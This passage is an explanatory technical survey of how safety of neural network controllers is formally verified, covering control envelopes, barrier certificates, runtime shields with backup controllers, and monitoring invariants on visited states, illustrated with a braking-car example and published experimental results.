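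This is strong evidence that separating the network from the dynamics helps with large networks, but much weaker evidence about large state spaces, because the maze has only two state variables. The algorithm halves a piece along every dimension at once, so each split in the maze produces four new pieces. With 12 splits, the algorithm called the network verifier 49 times, once for the original rectangle and four times for each split. In six dimensions a split would produce 64 pieces, and in twelve dimensions 4,096. The researchers also had to supply the rectangle, and in a continuous state space the algorithm may never stop splitting.

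### Proving the physics first

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a proof about the physics that doesn't mention the network. The proof concerns a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are permissible in each state. A person uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that any controller that follows the envelope stays safe forever. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that alternate between control decisions and continuous motion.

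In the car example, an envelope could allow an action if it leads to a speed v' with

d ≥ v'(v'+1)/2

After the step, the distance is d - v', which is then at least v'(v'-1)/2, so the car is still in I. A few lines of algebra prove this for every controller. Braking is always allowed inside I, so the controller always has an allowed action. It remains only to check whether the learned policy ever chooses a forbidden action at a state in I. It does at (4, 3), where it coasts even though coasting at speed 3 requires a distance of at least 6. This query does not involve the car's motion, and for a real vehicle it would not involve the differential equations.

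The query can still contain polynomial conditions in complicated logical combinations, while most network verifiers accept only simple combinations of linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the polynomial conditions with linear pieces, divide the inputs into regions, and pass each region to an existing verifier. When that verifier reports a counterexample, the tool identifies a surrounding region where the network is a linear function. An SMT solver can then check the original polynomial condition exactly in that region, using only the network's inputs as variables. This removes false alarms introduced by the approximation.

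Their largest case was a set of neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They used an envelope that other researchers had already proved for this problem and checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory, for the case where the other aircraft flies level. Two were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and finding all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one example, a network switched its advice from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

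The two proofs cover unlimited time and a wide range of heights, speeds and times to collision. They don't cover situations in which the network gives no alert, and a less complete search found failures in both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The method is most attractive where control engineers have already done the hard mathematical work. After retraining a network, one has to repeat the network check but not the proof about the physics.

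### A learner and a verifier

If nobody has an invariant, a program can search for one by trial and error. A learner proposes a candidate, and a verifier either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which the learner uses to improve the candidate. Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

Here is how it might go for the car that always brakes:

1. The learner proposes d ≥ 0. The verifier returns (0, 2), from which braking leads to a crash.
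2. The learner proposes d ≥ v-1 for moving cars, which excludes (0, 2). The verifier returns (2, 3), because braking leads from there to (0, 2).
3. The learner proposes d ≥ v(v-1)/2. The verifier finds no counterexample, and the search is over.

A counterexample consists of a state and its successor. In principle the learner can either remove the state from the candidate or add the successor to it. In this example the successors are unsafe or doomed, so the learner has to remove the state.

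For more complicated systems, the candidate is often a neural network B that represents the barrier function, and the learner trains it on sampled states plus all the counterexamples found so far. The learner could also propose a simple program together with its invariant. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because only the verifier's final answer counts as a proof. However, the verifier has to solve a new query in every round, and there may be many rounds. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran FOSSIL, a tool of this type, on a linear system with eight variables, it averaged 17 rounds and 48 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. If the loop fails, the system may still be safe, since the learner may not have found a suitable function.

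### Why dimension is so expensive

Splitting takes more computation in higher dimensions for geometric reasons. Deep inside I, rough bounds are enough because the next state is far from the boundary. Near the boundary, the margin for error may be very small, so the pieces have to be small too. In experiments by Vertovec and colleagues, the verifier had to split most finely where the barrier function or its invariance condition was close to zero.

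The boundary of a set in n dimensions has n-1 dimensions. If each piece near the boundary can be only a hundredth as wide as the set, covering the boundary takes about 100^(n-1) pieces, or about 100 for two variables and 10 billion for six. Faster hardware reduces the time per piece, but each added variable multiplies the number of pieces by about 100, which soon outweighs the speedup.

Exact solvers don't need to cover the set with small pieces, but their worst case is no better. The standard exact algorithm for polynomial conditions takes doubly exponential time, growing roughly as 2^(2^V) for V variables. In a direct encoding, every neuron adds a variable. For a query with M elementary conditions, N neurons and n inputs, Teuber and colleagues give a worst case of about 2^(M + 2^(N+n)) for that encoding and 2^(M + N + 2^n) for their own method. Their method greatly lowers the bound by moving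 N out of the upper exponent, but the bound is still doubly exponential in n. Solvers are useful because they typically run much faster than these worst cases.

None of this work depends on how much of I the policy reaches. For the car's candidate J, the solver has to rule out counterexamples even in the 18 states that the learned policy never reaches.

### What structure can save

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 exploit structure that general-purpose solvers don't use, which lets them check larger networks and, in special cases, much larger systems.

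Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. Some action must achieve dh/dt ≥ -α(h), which depends on the gradient of the network h as well as its value, so they extend linear bound propagation to gradients. They also replace the dynamics with linear approximations whose error they can bound, and combine these results into linear bounds on the whole condition. If the lower bound is nonnegative throughout a region, the condition holds there. If the upper bound is negative at some state, that state is a counterexample. Otherwise, they split the region along its longest edge, which avoids halving every dimension at once.

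The control input enters the dynamics linearly, so the best action for increasing h is always at an extreme of the permitted range, like full braking in the car. The verifier therefore doesn't have to search over the actions in between.

On systems with two to four variables, the method verified every network tested. Two of the proofs, for networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and more than three million regions for a network with two layers of 64 neurons, so network size is not the only obstacle. These are proofs of control invariance, so they don't cover the learned policy's own choices.

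Ren and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is a linear function, h(x) = w·x + b, inside each one. Because time is continuous here, they need to check only the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through. In each of these, they check Nagumo's condition, which requires w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point, where f(x) is now the velocity dx/dt of the closed loop.

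The algorithm finds a first boundary region by repeatedly halving a line between an initial state and an unsafe state. It then moves across shared sides to neighboring regions until it has found every boundary region, assuming the boundary is connected. At the corners where regions meet, h has no gradient, so an earlier exact method had to examine every combination of the regions meeting there, up to 2^k - 1 combinations for k regions. Ren and colleagues prove that checking each region separately is sufficient. Their condition is also necessary, so a violation proves that the set is not invariant.

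They tested 24 trained candidates and found 7 of them invalid, a useful reminder that training alone doesn't produce a certificate. The times show how far this exactness stretches:

| State variables | Dynamics | Neurons in each hidden layer | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nonlinear | 96, 96 | 774 |
| 3 | nonlinear | 96, 96 | 19,686 |
| 4 | linear | 12, 12 | 55 |
| 4 | linear | 24, 24 | 22,571 |
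| 6 | nonlinear | 8, 8 | 348 |
| 6 | nonlinear | 12, 12 | 31,113 |

Checking the 96-neuron networks took about 25 times longer with three variables than with two, though the two systems also differ in other ways. With six variables, checking a network of only 24 neurons took more than eight and a half hours. Restricting the check to the boundary removes one dimension from the problem, but the number of regions along the boundary still grows quickly.

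### Building the proof into training

The other two methods train a network so that it will be easy to verify. Kranzlmüller and colleagues replace the rounds of learning and verifying with a single training process for the barrier function B. Ordinary training measures errors at sampled points. Theirs passes whole sets of states through the network and calculates an upper limit on the error anywhere in each set. The total error, or loss, has three parts:

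- It is positive if the lower bound on B over the unsafe states is not safely above 0.
- It is positive if the upper bound on B over the initial states is above 0.
- It is positive if the upper bound on dB/dt is not safely below 0 somewhere on the boundary B = 0.

The bounds cover every state in each set, so a total loss of zero is a proof. The boundary is the hardest part, since it moves whenever training changes B. The program therefore covers it again with simple sets in each training step, by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where B can't be zero.

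The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine variables. It averaged 1.1 seconds on the nine-variable system and 1.0 second on the eight-variable linear system that had taken FOSSIL 48 seconds. The slowest system took 19 seconds. It had only two variables but contained exponential terms, so the difficulty here depended more on the dynamics than on the number of variables.

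These networks are tiny, however. The three designs compared have between five and ten neurons per layer. The simplest solved a four-variable linear system every time but never solved the exponential one, while the deepest solved the linear system in only 30% to 50% of runs. The time per training step grows only polynomially with the network's width, but it is also proportional to the number of sets that cover the boundary, which may be very large for a system with a complicated boundary in many dimensions.

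*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* by Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) trains the policy until the system can no longer leave a polytope, a region with flat sides, that the engineer has chosen. For an n-dimensional box, it is enough to bound the motion on each of the 2n faces and check that the system moves inwards or along the face. Because the number of faces grows in proportion to n, this avoids the exponential growth that comes from cutting the boundary into small pieces.

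Boxes are often too simple to be invariants. Let p be an object's position and q its velocity, so that dp/dt = q, and let the controller choose the acceleration dq/dt = u. If the object starts at p = 1, q = 1, no controller can keep it in the box where p and q both lie between -1 and 1, because its position is increasing and no finite force can stop it instantly. The car's invariant links distance and speed for the same reason.

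Requiring p + q to lie between -1 and 1 as well cuts off the bad corners. With u = -2p - 3q, the new region is invariant:

- Where p = 1, q is at most 0, so p can't increase.
- Where q = 1, p is at least -1, so dq/dt = -2p - 3 is at most -1.
- Where p + q = 1, d(p+q)/dt = q - 2p - 3q = -2.

The opposite faces work the same way. To check such a region automatically, the method treats p + q as an extra variable. The polytope then becomes part of a box in a higher-dimensional space, and the program can check it one face at a time, using the known relation between the variables to tighten the bounds. Any violation adds to the training loss, so training pushes the policy towards passing the test.

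The largest experiment used a platoon of 28 vehicles, each with a position and a speed, for a total of 56 state variables. One network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons controlled all the vehicles. Preparing the program took 478 seconds and training took another 1,040, for a total of about 25 minutes. With four vehicles, the total was 43 seconds.

This problem has by far the most variables of any in these experiments, but it suits the method unusually well. The vehicles all have the same simple dynamics, each responds to only a few others, and the polytope uses three quantities per vehicle. The test is also sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can fail it and still keep the system in the polytope. On a three-variable model of a segway, the method certified a region with about a hundredth of the volume of one that an earlier method had certified by sampling the boundary. It took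 150 seconds, however, while the earlier method took 2,758.

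## How does a proved invariant become a shield around a neural policy?

A proof about a neural policy must cover the network's behavior at every state in I. A shield can avoid that work because its proof only needs to cover the backup controller, which an engineer can keep simple. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) built shields of this kind for continuous systems in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier shields came from games with finitely many states, so continuous systems first needed a finite abstraction, which the 2019 method does not require. It writes a short program that imitates the trained network, proves an invariant for the program, and uses the program as the backup controller β.

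### A simple stand-in for the network

Their running example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to balance on its end. Its state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. Both start within 20 degrees (or degrees per second) of zero, and the state is unsafe if either reaches 90. The engineer supplies a template for the program, in this case

a = θ1·η + θ2·ω

and the algorithm has to find the two numbers θ1 and θ2.

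The algorithm starts with θ1 and θ2 at zero. In each round, it creates two versions of the program by shifting these values slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then simulates both. A version scores well if its actions are close to those the network would have chosen in the same states, and loses heavily for entering an unsafe state. The algorithm then moves θ1 and θ2 towards the better version. For the pendulum, it found a = -12.05η - 5.87ω, which pushes back against both tilt and rotation.

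The algorithm uses the network only as an oracle, querying it for its action in a given state without using its weights. The backup controller imitates the network because a controller that resembles it should have to overrule it less often. Imitation can also make the search easier. When the researchers restricted the pendulum's control actions to the range from -1 to 1, they couldn't train a safe linear program directly, despite many attempts at tuning, but they found one quickly by imitating a trained network.

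Next, a solver uses the sum-of-squares method to search for a polynomial barrier certificate for the program, normally of degree 4 or less. The program is a short formula, so the solver does not have to analyze the neural network.

### Joining several invariants

A single linear formula may not be safe from every initial state. If the solver finds no invariant, the algorithm picks an initial state, restricts the problem to a smaller region around it, and fits a new program there. It keeps halving the region until a proof succeeds. Then the SMT solver Z3 searches for an initial state outside the invariants found so far. If Z3 finds one, that state becomes the centre of the next region, and the process repeats until the invariants cover all of X0.

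Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on an oscillator with two state variables, x and y. Initially x is between -2.5 and 2.5 and y is between -2 and 2, and both must stay between -5 and 5. The first program, 0.39x - 1.41y, had an invariant I1 that missed the initial state (2.249, 2). Starting from that state, the algorithm found a second program, 0.88x - 2.34y, with an invariant I2 that covered the remaining initial states. The backup controller uses the first program inside I1 and the second in the rest of I2.

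The union of I1 and I2 is an inductive invariant of this combined controller, so the system may cross from one set to the other but can't leave the union. From a state in I1, the first formula leads to another state in I1. From any other state in the union, the second formula leads to a state in I2.

The algorithm may run forever, because the regions can keep shrinking. That could happen if the template is too simple or if some initial state can't be kept safe. In the experiments, the algorithm finished on all 15 systems and needed at most four formulas.

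### Testing one action at a time

While the system runs, the shield uses the model to predict where the network's action would lead:

x' = f(x, π(x))

If x' is in I, the shield lets the network act. Otherwise it carries out β(x).

The safety proof is again an induction. Suppose the current state is in I. If the network acts, the next state is in I because the shield has just checked that it is. If the program acts, the next state is in I because the solver proved that β never leaves I. Since the system starts in I and I contains no unsafe states, the run stays safe.

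The step condition thus has two parts, one for the program and one for the network. Engineers must prove the program's part for every state in I, since the network may lead the system to any of them before the program has to take over. They only need to test the network's part at each state the system visits, so they could retrain the network, or replace it with a random number generator, and the same invariant would still keep the system safe.

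The shield has to check the predicted next state, because the proof about β no longer applies once the system has left I. The prediction must also be correct. Zhu and colleagues' model advances time in steps of 0.01 seconds and replaces functions such as sines with polynomials, so the theorem is about that model.

For the car, with braking as β, testing whether the next state is in I gives the control envelope from the previous section. It allows an action that leads to speed v' if

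d ≥ v'(v'+1)/2

The shield enforces the envelope as the car drives, so a verifier no longer has to check that the network obeys it everywhere in I.

Suppose the car is at (10, 4). Accelerating to speed 5 would require a distance of 15, so the shield refuses it. Holding speed 4 requires exactly 10, so the shield allows it. The learned policy does hold its speed here, and the run continues as follows:

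| State | Policy's action | Distance required | Action carried out | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | coast | 10 | coast | (6, 4) |
| (6, 4) | coast | 10 | brake | (3, 3) |
| (3, 3) | brake | 3 | brake | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2) | brake | 1 | brake | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | brake | 0 | brake | (0, 0) |

After the shield intervenes once, the car stops just touching the wall. Without the shield, the car would coast from (6, 4) to (2, 4) and crash on the next step. The shield also fixes the bug at (4, 3).

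### How often did the program have to act?

Zhu and colleagues tested their shields on 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables. For each system they simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. On seven of the simpler systems the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The other eight are more informative:

| System | Variables | Failed runs without shield | Interventions with shield | Extra running time | Time to build shield (s) |
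|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 67 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 1,107 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 998 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 185 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 183 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 609 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1,217 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 618 |

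The shields prevented every failure. For the pendulum, the network had two hidden layers with 240 and 200 neurons, and the backup controller needed three linear formulas. The shield intervened 65 times in five million decisions. This is close to the minimum of 60, because 60 runs would have failed without the shield and each needed at least one intervention.

The eight-car platoon needed many more interventions than it had failures. After a correction, its network often proposed another unsafe action on the next step, so the program had to intervene several times before the network could safely resume. The oscillator with a filter had the most trouble, with interventions in nearly 2% of all decisions. About 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe action, and the rest were unnecessary.

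Even if the program is safe, the network is worth keeping because the program alone took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state on all 15 systems. On the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the program took 1,913 steps on average, compared with 681 for the shielded network. On the self-driving task, the program took 514 steps and the shielded network took 146.

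A new shield can also adapt an old network to new requirements. Zhu and colleagues tightened the limits to 30 degrees for a pendulum network trained with the 90-degree limits, and the network failed in 41 of 1,000 runs. A new program and invariant prevented all 41 failures with 414 interventions, or about 0.008% of decisions. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the old network failed in 203 runs. Building a new shield took 392 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500. But that shield intervened 108,320 times, so the car often relied on the backup program to get around the obstacle.

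### What a small invariant costs

A shield is more permissive than another if it allows every action the other allows and some others. With the membership test, a larger invariant gives a shield that is at least as permissive, because any action that leads into the smaller set also leads into the larger one. For ordinary safety requirements there is a single most permissive controller, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) uses it to build shields that intervene as little as possible. The car's shield already intervenes as little as possible, since I is the car's largest control invariant set. Heck and colleagues show that if the requirement limits the probability of a violation, there are generally many shields that cannot be made more permissive.

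Solvers usually find invariants smaller than the largest possible one. A low-degree polynomial may fit the safe region poorly. The invariant is also specific to one program, so it must exclude states from which only a better controller could recover.

The car shows how much this can matter. The smaller set J, which adds the condition v ≤ 2, is also an inductive invariant of the braking controller, and a shield based on J is just as safe. But suppose the car starts at rest 100 units from the wall. With the shield based on I, it can accelerate to speed 10 and brake again, reaching the wall in 19 steps because

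1 + 2 + ... + 9 + 10 + 9 + ... + 2 + 1 = 100

With the shield based on J, the trip takes at least 51 steps. More training can't recover the lost time, because the shield blocks every faster trip. A policy trained under this shield might learn never to propose a speed above 2, and then the shield would never intervene. A low number of interventions therefore doesn't show that a shield has little effect on performance.

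Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proves that if the shield is permissive enough, the best policy a learner can find with it in place will, in the long run, achieve as much reward as the best safe policy without it. Oh recommends both training and deploying with the most permissive shield available. The theorem doesn't apply to a shield like the one based on J, which rules out the best safe policy.

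Engineers can get a larger invariant by allowing a polynomial of higher degree, but finding and evaluating it takes more computation. Zhu and colleagues compared three degrees, with a limit of two hours for finding an invariant:

| System | Degree | Time to find invariant (s) | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 22.6 | 40,542 | 7.8% |
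| Pendulum | 8 | 23.6 | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving | 2 | none found | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 24.0 | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 25.1 | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Eight-car platoon | 2 | 172.9 | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 4 | 540.2 | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 8 | none found | – | – |

The intervention counts are much higher than in the main experiment, so only the differences between degrees mean much here. For the pendulum, going from degree 4 to 8 removed about a quarter of the interventions and added little running time. For the self-driving task, it removed only 4% and almost quadrupled the extra running time. For the platoon, degree 8 was infeasible. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 terms in two variables but 735,471 in sixteen, so the invariant still makes the proof hard in high dimensions, even though the proof no longer involves the network.

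### Improving the shield during training

The 2019 shields protected networks only after training. A shield can also protect a learner during training, starting with its first action, but someone has to build it before the network has learned a policy worth imitating. Such a shield may be very conservative and keep the learner out of the most rewarding parts of the state space.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed this problem with a system called REVEL, which updates the shield along with the network. An engineer supplies a first backup controller and its invariant, and REVEL then repeats three operations:

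1. It trains a network to imitate the current backup controller.
2. It improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the shield switched on. The backup controller and the invariant stay fixed, so every version of the network is safe to run.
3. It fits a new backup controller to the improved, shielded policy and proves a new invariant for it.

Fitting the new controller is the difficult part, because it has to be both similar to the shielded policy and provably safe. REVEL uses controllers made of linear pieces. It splits a region of the state space in two and adjusts a separate linear formula in each half. Before each adjustment, it verifies a small range of formulas around the current one and keeps the adjustment within that range. It never has to verify the network, which leading tools failed to do within half an hour for any of the networks in these experiments.

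REVEL's runtime test also accounts for disturbances. It uses a worst-case model to compute every state that could follow the network's action, and allows the action only if all of those states lie inside the invariant.

Anderson and colleagues ran REVEL on ten control tasks and compared it with a version whose shield never changed. Updating the shield led to better policies on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down early, while REVEL's car closed the gap to the car ahead faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. Two standard learning methods without shields violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten tasks. One of them, which is designed to limit violations, averaged 9,906 per training run on the pendulum.

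The proofs took up most of the computing time. On eight of the tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87% of it, and the slowest task spent about 7.7 hours on these updates. The safety requirements covered only a limited period, and the researchers had to construct each worst-case model by hand. Their analysis also shows why permissiveness matters for learning. When the shield intervenes, the result gives no information about the network's own choice, and their bound on the learner's shortfall grows with the probability of an intervention.

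### Shields made from linear controllers

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation needed for the proof by giving up imitation. They generate a family of linear controllers with a standard control-engineering method that balances deviation from a target state against control effort. An algorithm then searches for a safe schedule that switches between these controllers every 100 steps. Since the dynamics are linear too, the algorithm can calculate the range of possible states at each step by multiplying matrices.

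The largest verified system had 896 variables and took about 49 minutes on average. That system consists of 32 slightly different copies of a 28-variable helicopter, so it is much more regular than its size suggests. On 13 of 20 smaller systems, the tool from 2019 found no shield within an hour. The proof covers only the first 1,000 steps and applies directly only to linear dynamics with bounded noise. Within these limits, the method works well in training. Networks trained under the shield caused no violations, and they outperformed unshielded networks on 19 systems and did worse on four.

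Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, set out to reduce both the running cost and the number of interventions. Their tool, Aegis, synthesises a linear controller β and verifies it on a linear approximation of the dynamics. Its shield doesn't predict the next state or evaluate a polynomial. It lets the network act if

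|π(x) - β(x)| ≤ λ

and otherwise uses β(x). The threshold λ is a single number for the whole state space.

On eight systems, Aegis and the 2019 tool both prevented all failures in 1,000 runs. The averages favour Aegis on every measure:

| Measure | 2019 tool | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time (s) | 2.76 | 1.28 |
| Added memory (MB) | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build shield (s) | 337 | 112 |

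Aegis gives up the safety proof in exchange for these savings. It chooses λ by running simulations and looking for a value with no violations and few unnecessary interventions. Nothing guarantees that an action within λ of β(x) keeps the system in an invariant, so the induction fails whenever the network acts. Safety also depends heavily on λ: with random thresholds, an average of 117 in 1,000 runs violated the safety requirement. For any one system, 1,000 runs without a violation only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

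For the car with its braking controller, no threshold λ works. Coasting always differs from braking by 1, whether the car is at (10, 3), where coasting is harmless, or at (4, 3), where it is fatal. If λ is below 1, a car at rest can never move, and if λ is 1 or more, the shield allows the fatal action. Aegis's controllers steer towards a target state instead of always braking, so the difference between the actions is more informative, but the test still doesn't account for how close the system is to danger.

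Shi and colleagues also measured the time to reach a steady state. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average, the shielded networks 23.6 and the linear controllers 25.1. The shield took away most of the networks' speed advantage over the linear controllers, even though it intervened less than once per run on average.

### Neural certificates as filters

The invariant can also be a neural network, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, October 2026). Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates a value V(x) for each state x, equal to the worst violation of the safety requirement on the best possible run from x. A controller can stay safe from exactly the states with V(x) ≤ 0. Computing V exactly means solving a differential equation over the whole state space, which becomes infeasible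 with more than a few variables.

Clement and colleagues instead train a small network to approximate V for a fixed backup controller. An exact solver then checks that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 is safe and that the backup controller never leaves this set. The shield uses the same test as in 2019 and is proved safe by the same induction. It lets the learned policy act if V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0 and otherwise calls the backup controller.

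Their main contribution is a better way to find counterexamples during training. The usual search follows gradients from one state to a nearby violation and can miss violations elsewhere. Their method samples the whole state space and uses decision trees to mark out box-shaped regions full of violations, from which it can draw many training examples. They counted a state as safe if the backup controller, starting there, avoided a violation for 100 simulated steps. On a robot arm with six variables, the new search raised the share of safe states inside the certified set from 49% to 70% and cut the average total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. The certified set contained 97% of the safe states for a pendulum but only 45% for a cart-pole, where boxes fit the curved boundary poorly and the gradient search did about as well.

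Another test of the shield used a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to avoid obstacles. In a detailed simulation with a steering delay and disturbed measurements, the ordinary controller crashed in all five runs, and the backup controller on its own crashed in four. The shielded controller completed all five without a collision. It then avoided six obstacles on a real track.

The backup controller's crashes are a reason for caution about the proof that this controller can never leave the certified set if it starts there. The proof assumes that the verified model matches the real dynamics exactly, but the model keeps the width of the free corridor constant and leaves out the steering delay. In the simulation, the shield adjusted its prediction for the delay and also braked whenever the predicted state fell outside the certified set, an emergency measure that the proof doesn't cover. The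 five successful runs are therefore better evidence for the whole design than for the certificate, and with so few runs the true crash rate could still be as high as 45%. The shield also intervened often, in an average of 58% of decisions, and the certified set held about 62% of the safe states for this car.

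## What does it mean to verify an invariant only on visited states?

The 2019 shield tests the network only at visited states, but the computationally demanding proof about the backup controller β still covers all of I, including many states that no run will enter. One way to save work is to check the certificate's conditions only at visited states, which can mean at least four things. The resulting guarantees range from almost nothing to a complete safety proof.

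### Four claims under one phrase

| Where the conditions hold | When we can know it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| On the trace of one run | After the run | That run was safe |
| On a lookahead region around the current state | During the run | This run stays safe until the lookahead ends |
| On every state reachable under π | Before deployment, if a program can bound the reachable set | Every run of π from a permitted start is safe |
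| On states sampled from past runs | After collecting the runs | A new run of the same kind is probably safe |

On the car's run from distance 10, every visited state is in I and leads to another state in I. The run was therefore safe, but the seven distances already show that. The check proves nothing about the run from (7, 3), which ends in the wall. The check also comes late. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) deals with systems whose dynamics are unknown. Its monitor estimates how fast a barrier function is changing from two successive observations, so it can't evaluate the step condition at a state until the system has left that state.

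If chance affects the next state, even a complete trace may not show whether the conditions held along it. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, study certificates that limit the expected change of a function at each step. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same amount with probability 1/4, so its expected distance falls by 0.005 per step. On a slope it slips more often and the certificate fails, but a single slip doesn't show this, since the robot slips on one step in four even when the certificate holds. Their monitor accumulates evidence over many steps and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is valid.

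A lookahead region also covers the near future. At (10, 2), a monitor without access to the policy's future actions must check three possible states after one step and nine after two. One of the nine, (3, 4), is doomed, so the check fails, even though the learned policy would coast safely to (8, 2) and then (6, 2). A failed check may therefore be a false alarm, but a successful one guarantees safety for the time it covers.

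To find all the states reachable under π, a program can run the whole set of initial states through the closed loop. The car's two initial states move from distances 9 and 10 at speed 0 to distances 8 and 9 at speed 1. After six steps they are at distances 1 and 2 at speed 0. The next step leaves them there, so the program has covered all 14 reachable states and can stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test for continuous systems. If the set of possible states at one step contains the set at the next, and the system can't have entered an unsafe state so far, the controller is safe forever.

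For continuous systems, the program usually has to use sets that are somewhat too large. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty, because the sets may become too coarse to prove or refute anything. The program can be exact when there are finitely many states. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a tool that checks a policy for managing blood platelet stocks by building only the part of the model that the trained policy can reach.

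The guarantee for reachable states is by far the strongest of the four, but it applies only to π. It no longer applies once someone retrains the policy, and it doesn't cover what happens after a shield overrides the policy.

Checking an invariant on states sampled from past runs supports only a probabilistic claim about whether it will hold on new runs with the same distribution and length. States within a run depend on each other, so 1,000 runs of 100 steps count as 1,000 independent observations, not 100,000.

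### The case for checking less

Restricting the check to reachable states doesn't weaken the safety proof. The induction that proves a run safe uses the step condition only at states the run has reached, so it doesn't depend on how the policy behaves at unreachable states.

Checking only visited states helps with the car's set I. The learned policy breaks the step condition at states such as (4, 3), but at none of the 14 reachable states. That is enough to prove the policy safe from both permitted starts without finding a smaller candidate such as J.

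Verifying an invariant only on visited states is difficult because it requires knowing which states are reachable, or at least a region that contains them all. Proving that no run leaves such a region is itself an invariance proof. For the car, "the speed never exceeds 2" is a claim about every run of the policy, so it needs its own proof by induction.

Watching an actual run avoids that proof and appears to take far less computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) give a simple count in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. They take the state space to be a unit cube in n dimensions and assume that the certificate and the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that their values change by at most some constant times the distance moved. Roughly, if the quantity in the certificate condition changes by at most L per unit of distance and clears its limit by c at one point,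 then the condition also holds at every point within distance c/L. A verifier can therefore check a grid of points spaced c/L apart.

Such a grid has about L/c points along each axis and about (L/c)^n in the whole cube. A trace is a curve, so a trace of length 1 needs about L/c points in any dimension. If L/c = 10, the cube needs 1,000,000 points when n = 6 and 10^12 when n = 12, while the trace needs 10 in both cases.

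Longer runs need more points, but this reduces the advantage only slightly. In six dimensions, a run would have to travel 100,000 times the width of the cube before its trace needed a million points.

### How much of the saving survives?

The count of 10 is valid only if the curve is known. If the model, the starting state and the policy are known exactly, a program can simulate the run in advance, but the result applies only to that starting state and a run without disturbances. Otherwise the trace is available only as the system moves, and by then a warning about the current state may be useless. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty may make the trace impossible to obtain during development. They check a lookahead region instead, because uncertainty remains manageable over short periods.

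But a lookahead region isn't a curve. Uncertainty about the actions or the disturbances generally spreads the possible states in every direction, so the region has the full n dimensions and the exponent comes back. If the region is a cube with sides of length r, it needs about (rL/c)^n points. Suppose again that n = 6 and L/c = 10, and that the monitor checks a new region ten times along a trace of length 1:

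| Side of region | Points per check | Points for ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 640 |
| 0.3 | 729 | 7,290 |
| 0.5 | 15,625 | 156,250 |
| 0.7 | 117,649 | 1,176,490 |

Checking small regions still takes far less computation than checking the entire cube. But if the regions have sides of 0.7, ten checks take more computation than checking the entire cube once, unless the monitor reuses earlier results. The monitor also has to finish each check before the system moves on, whereas a proof before deployment can run for a week.

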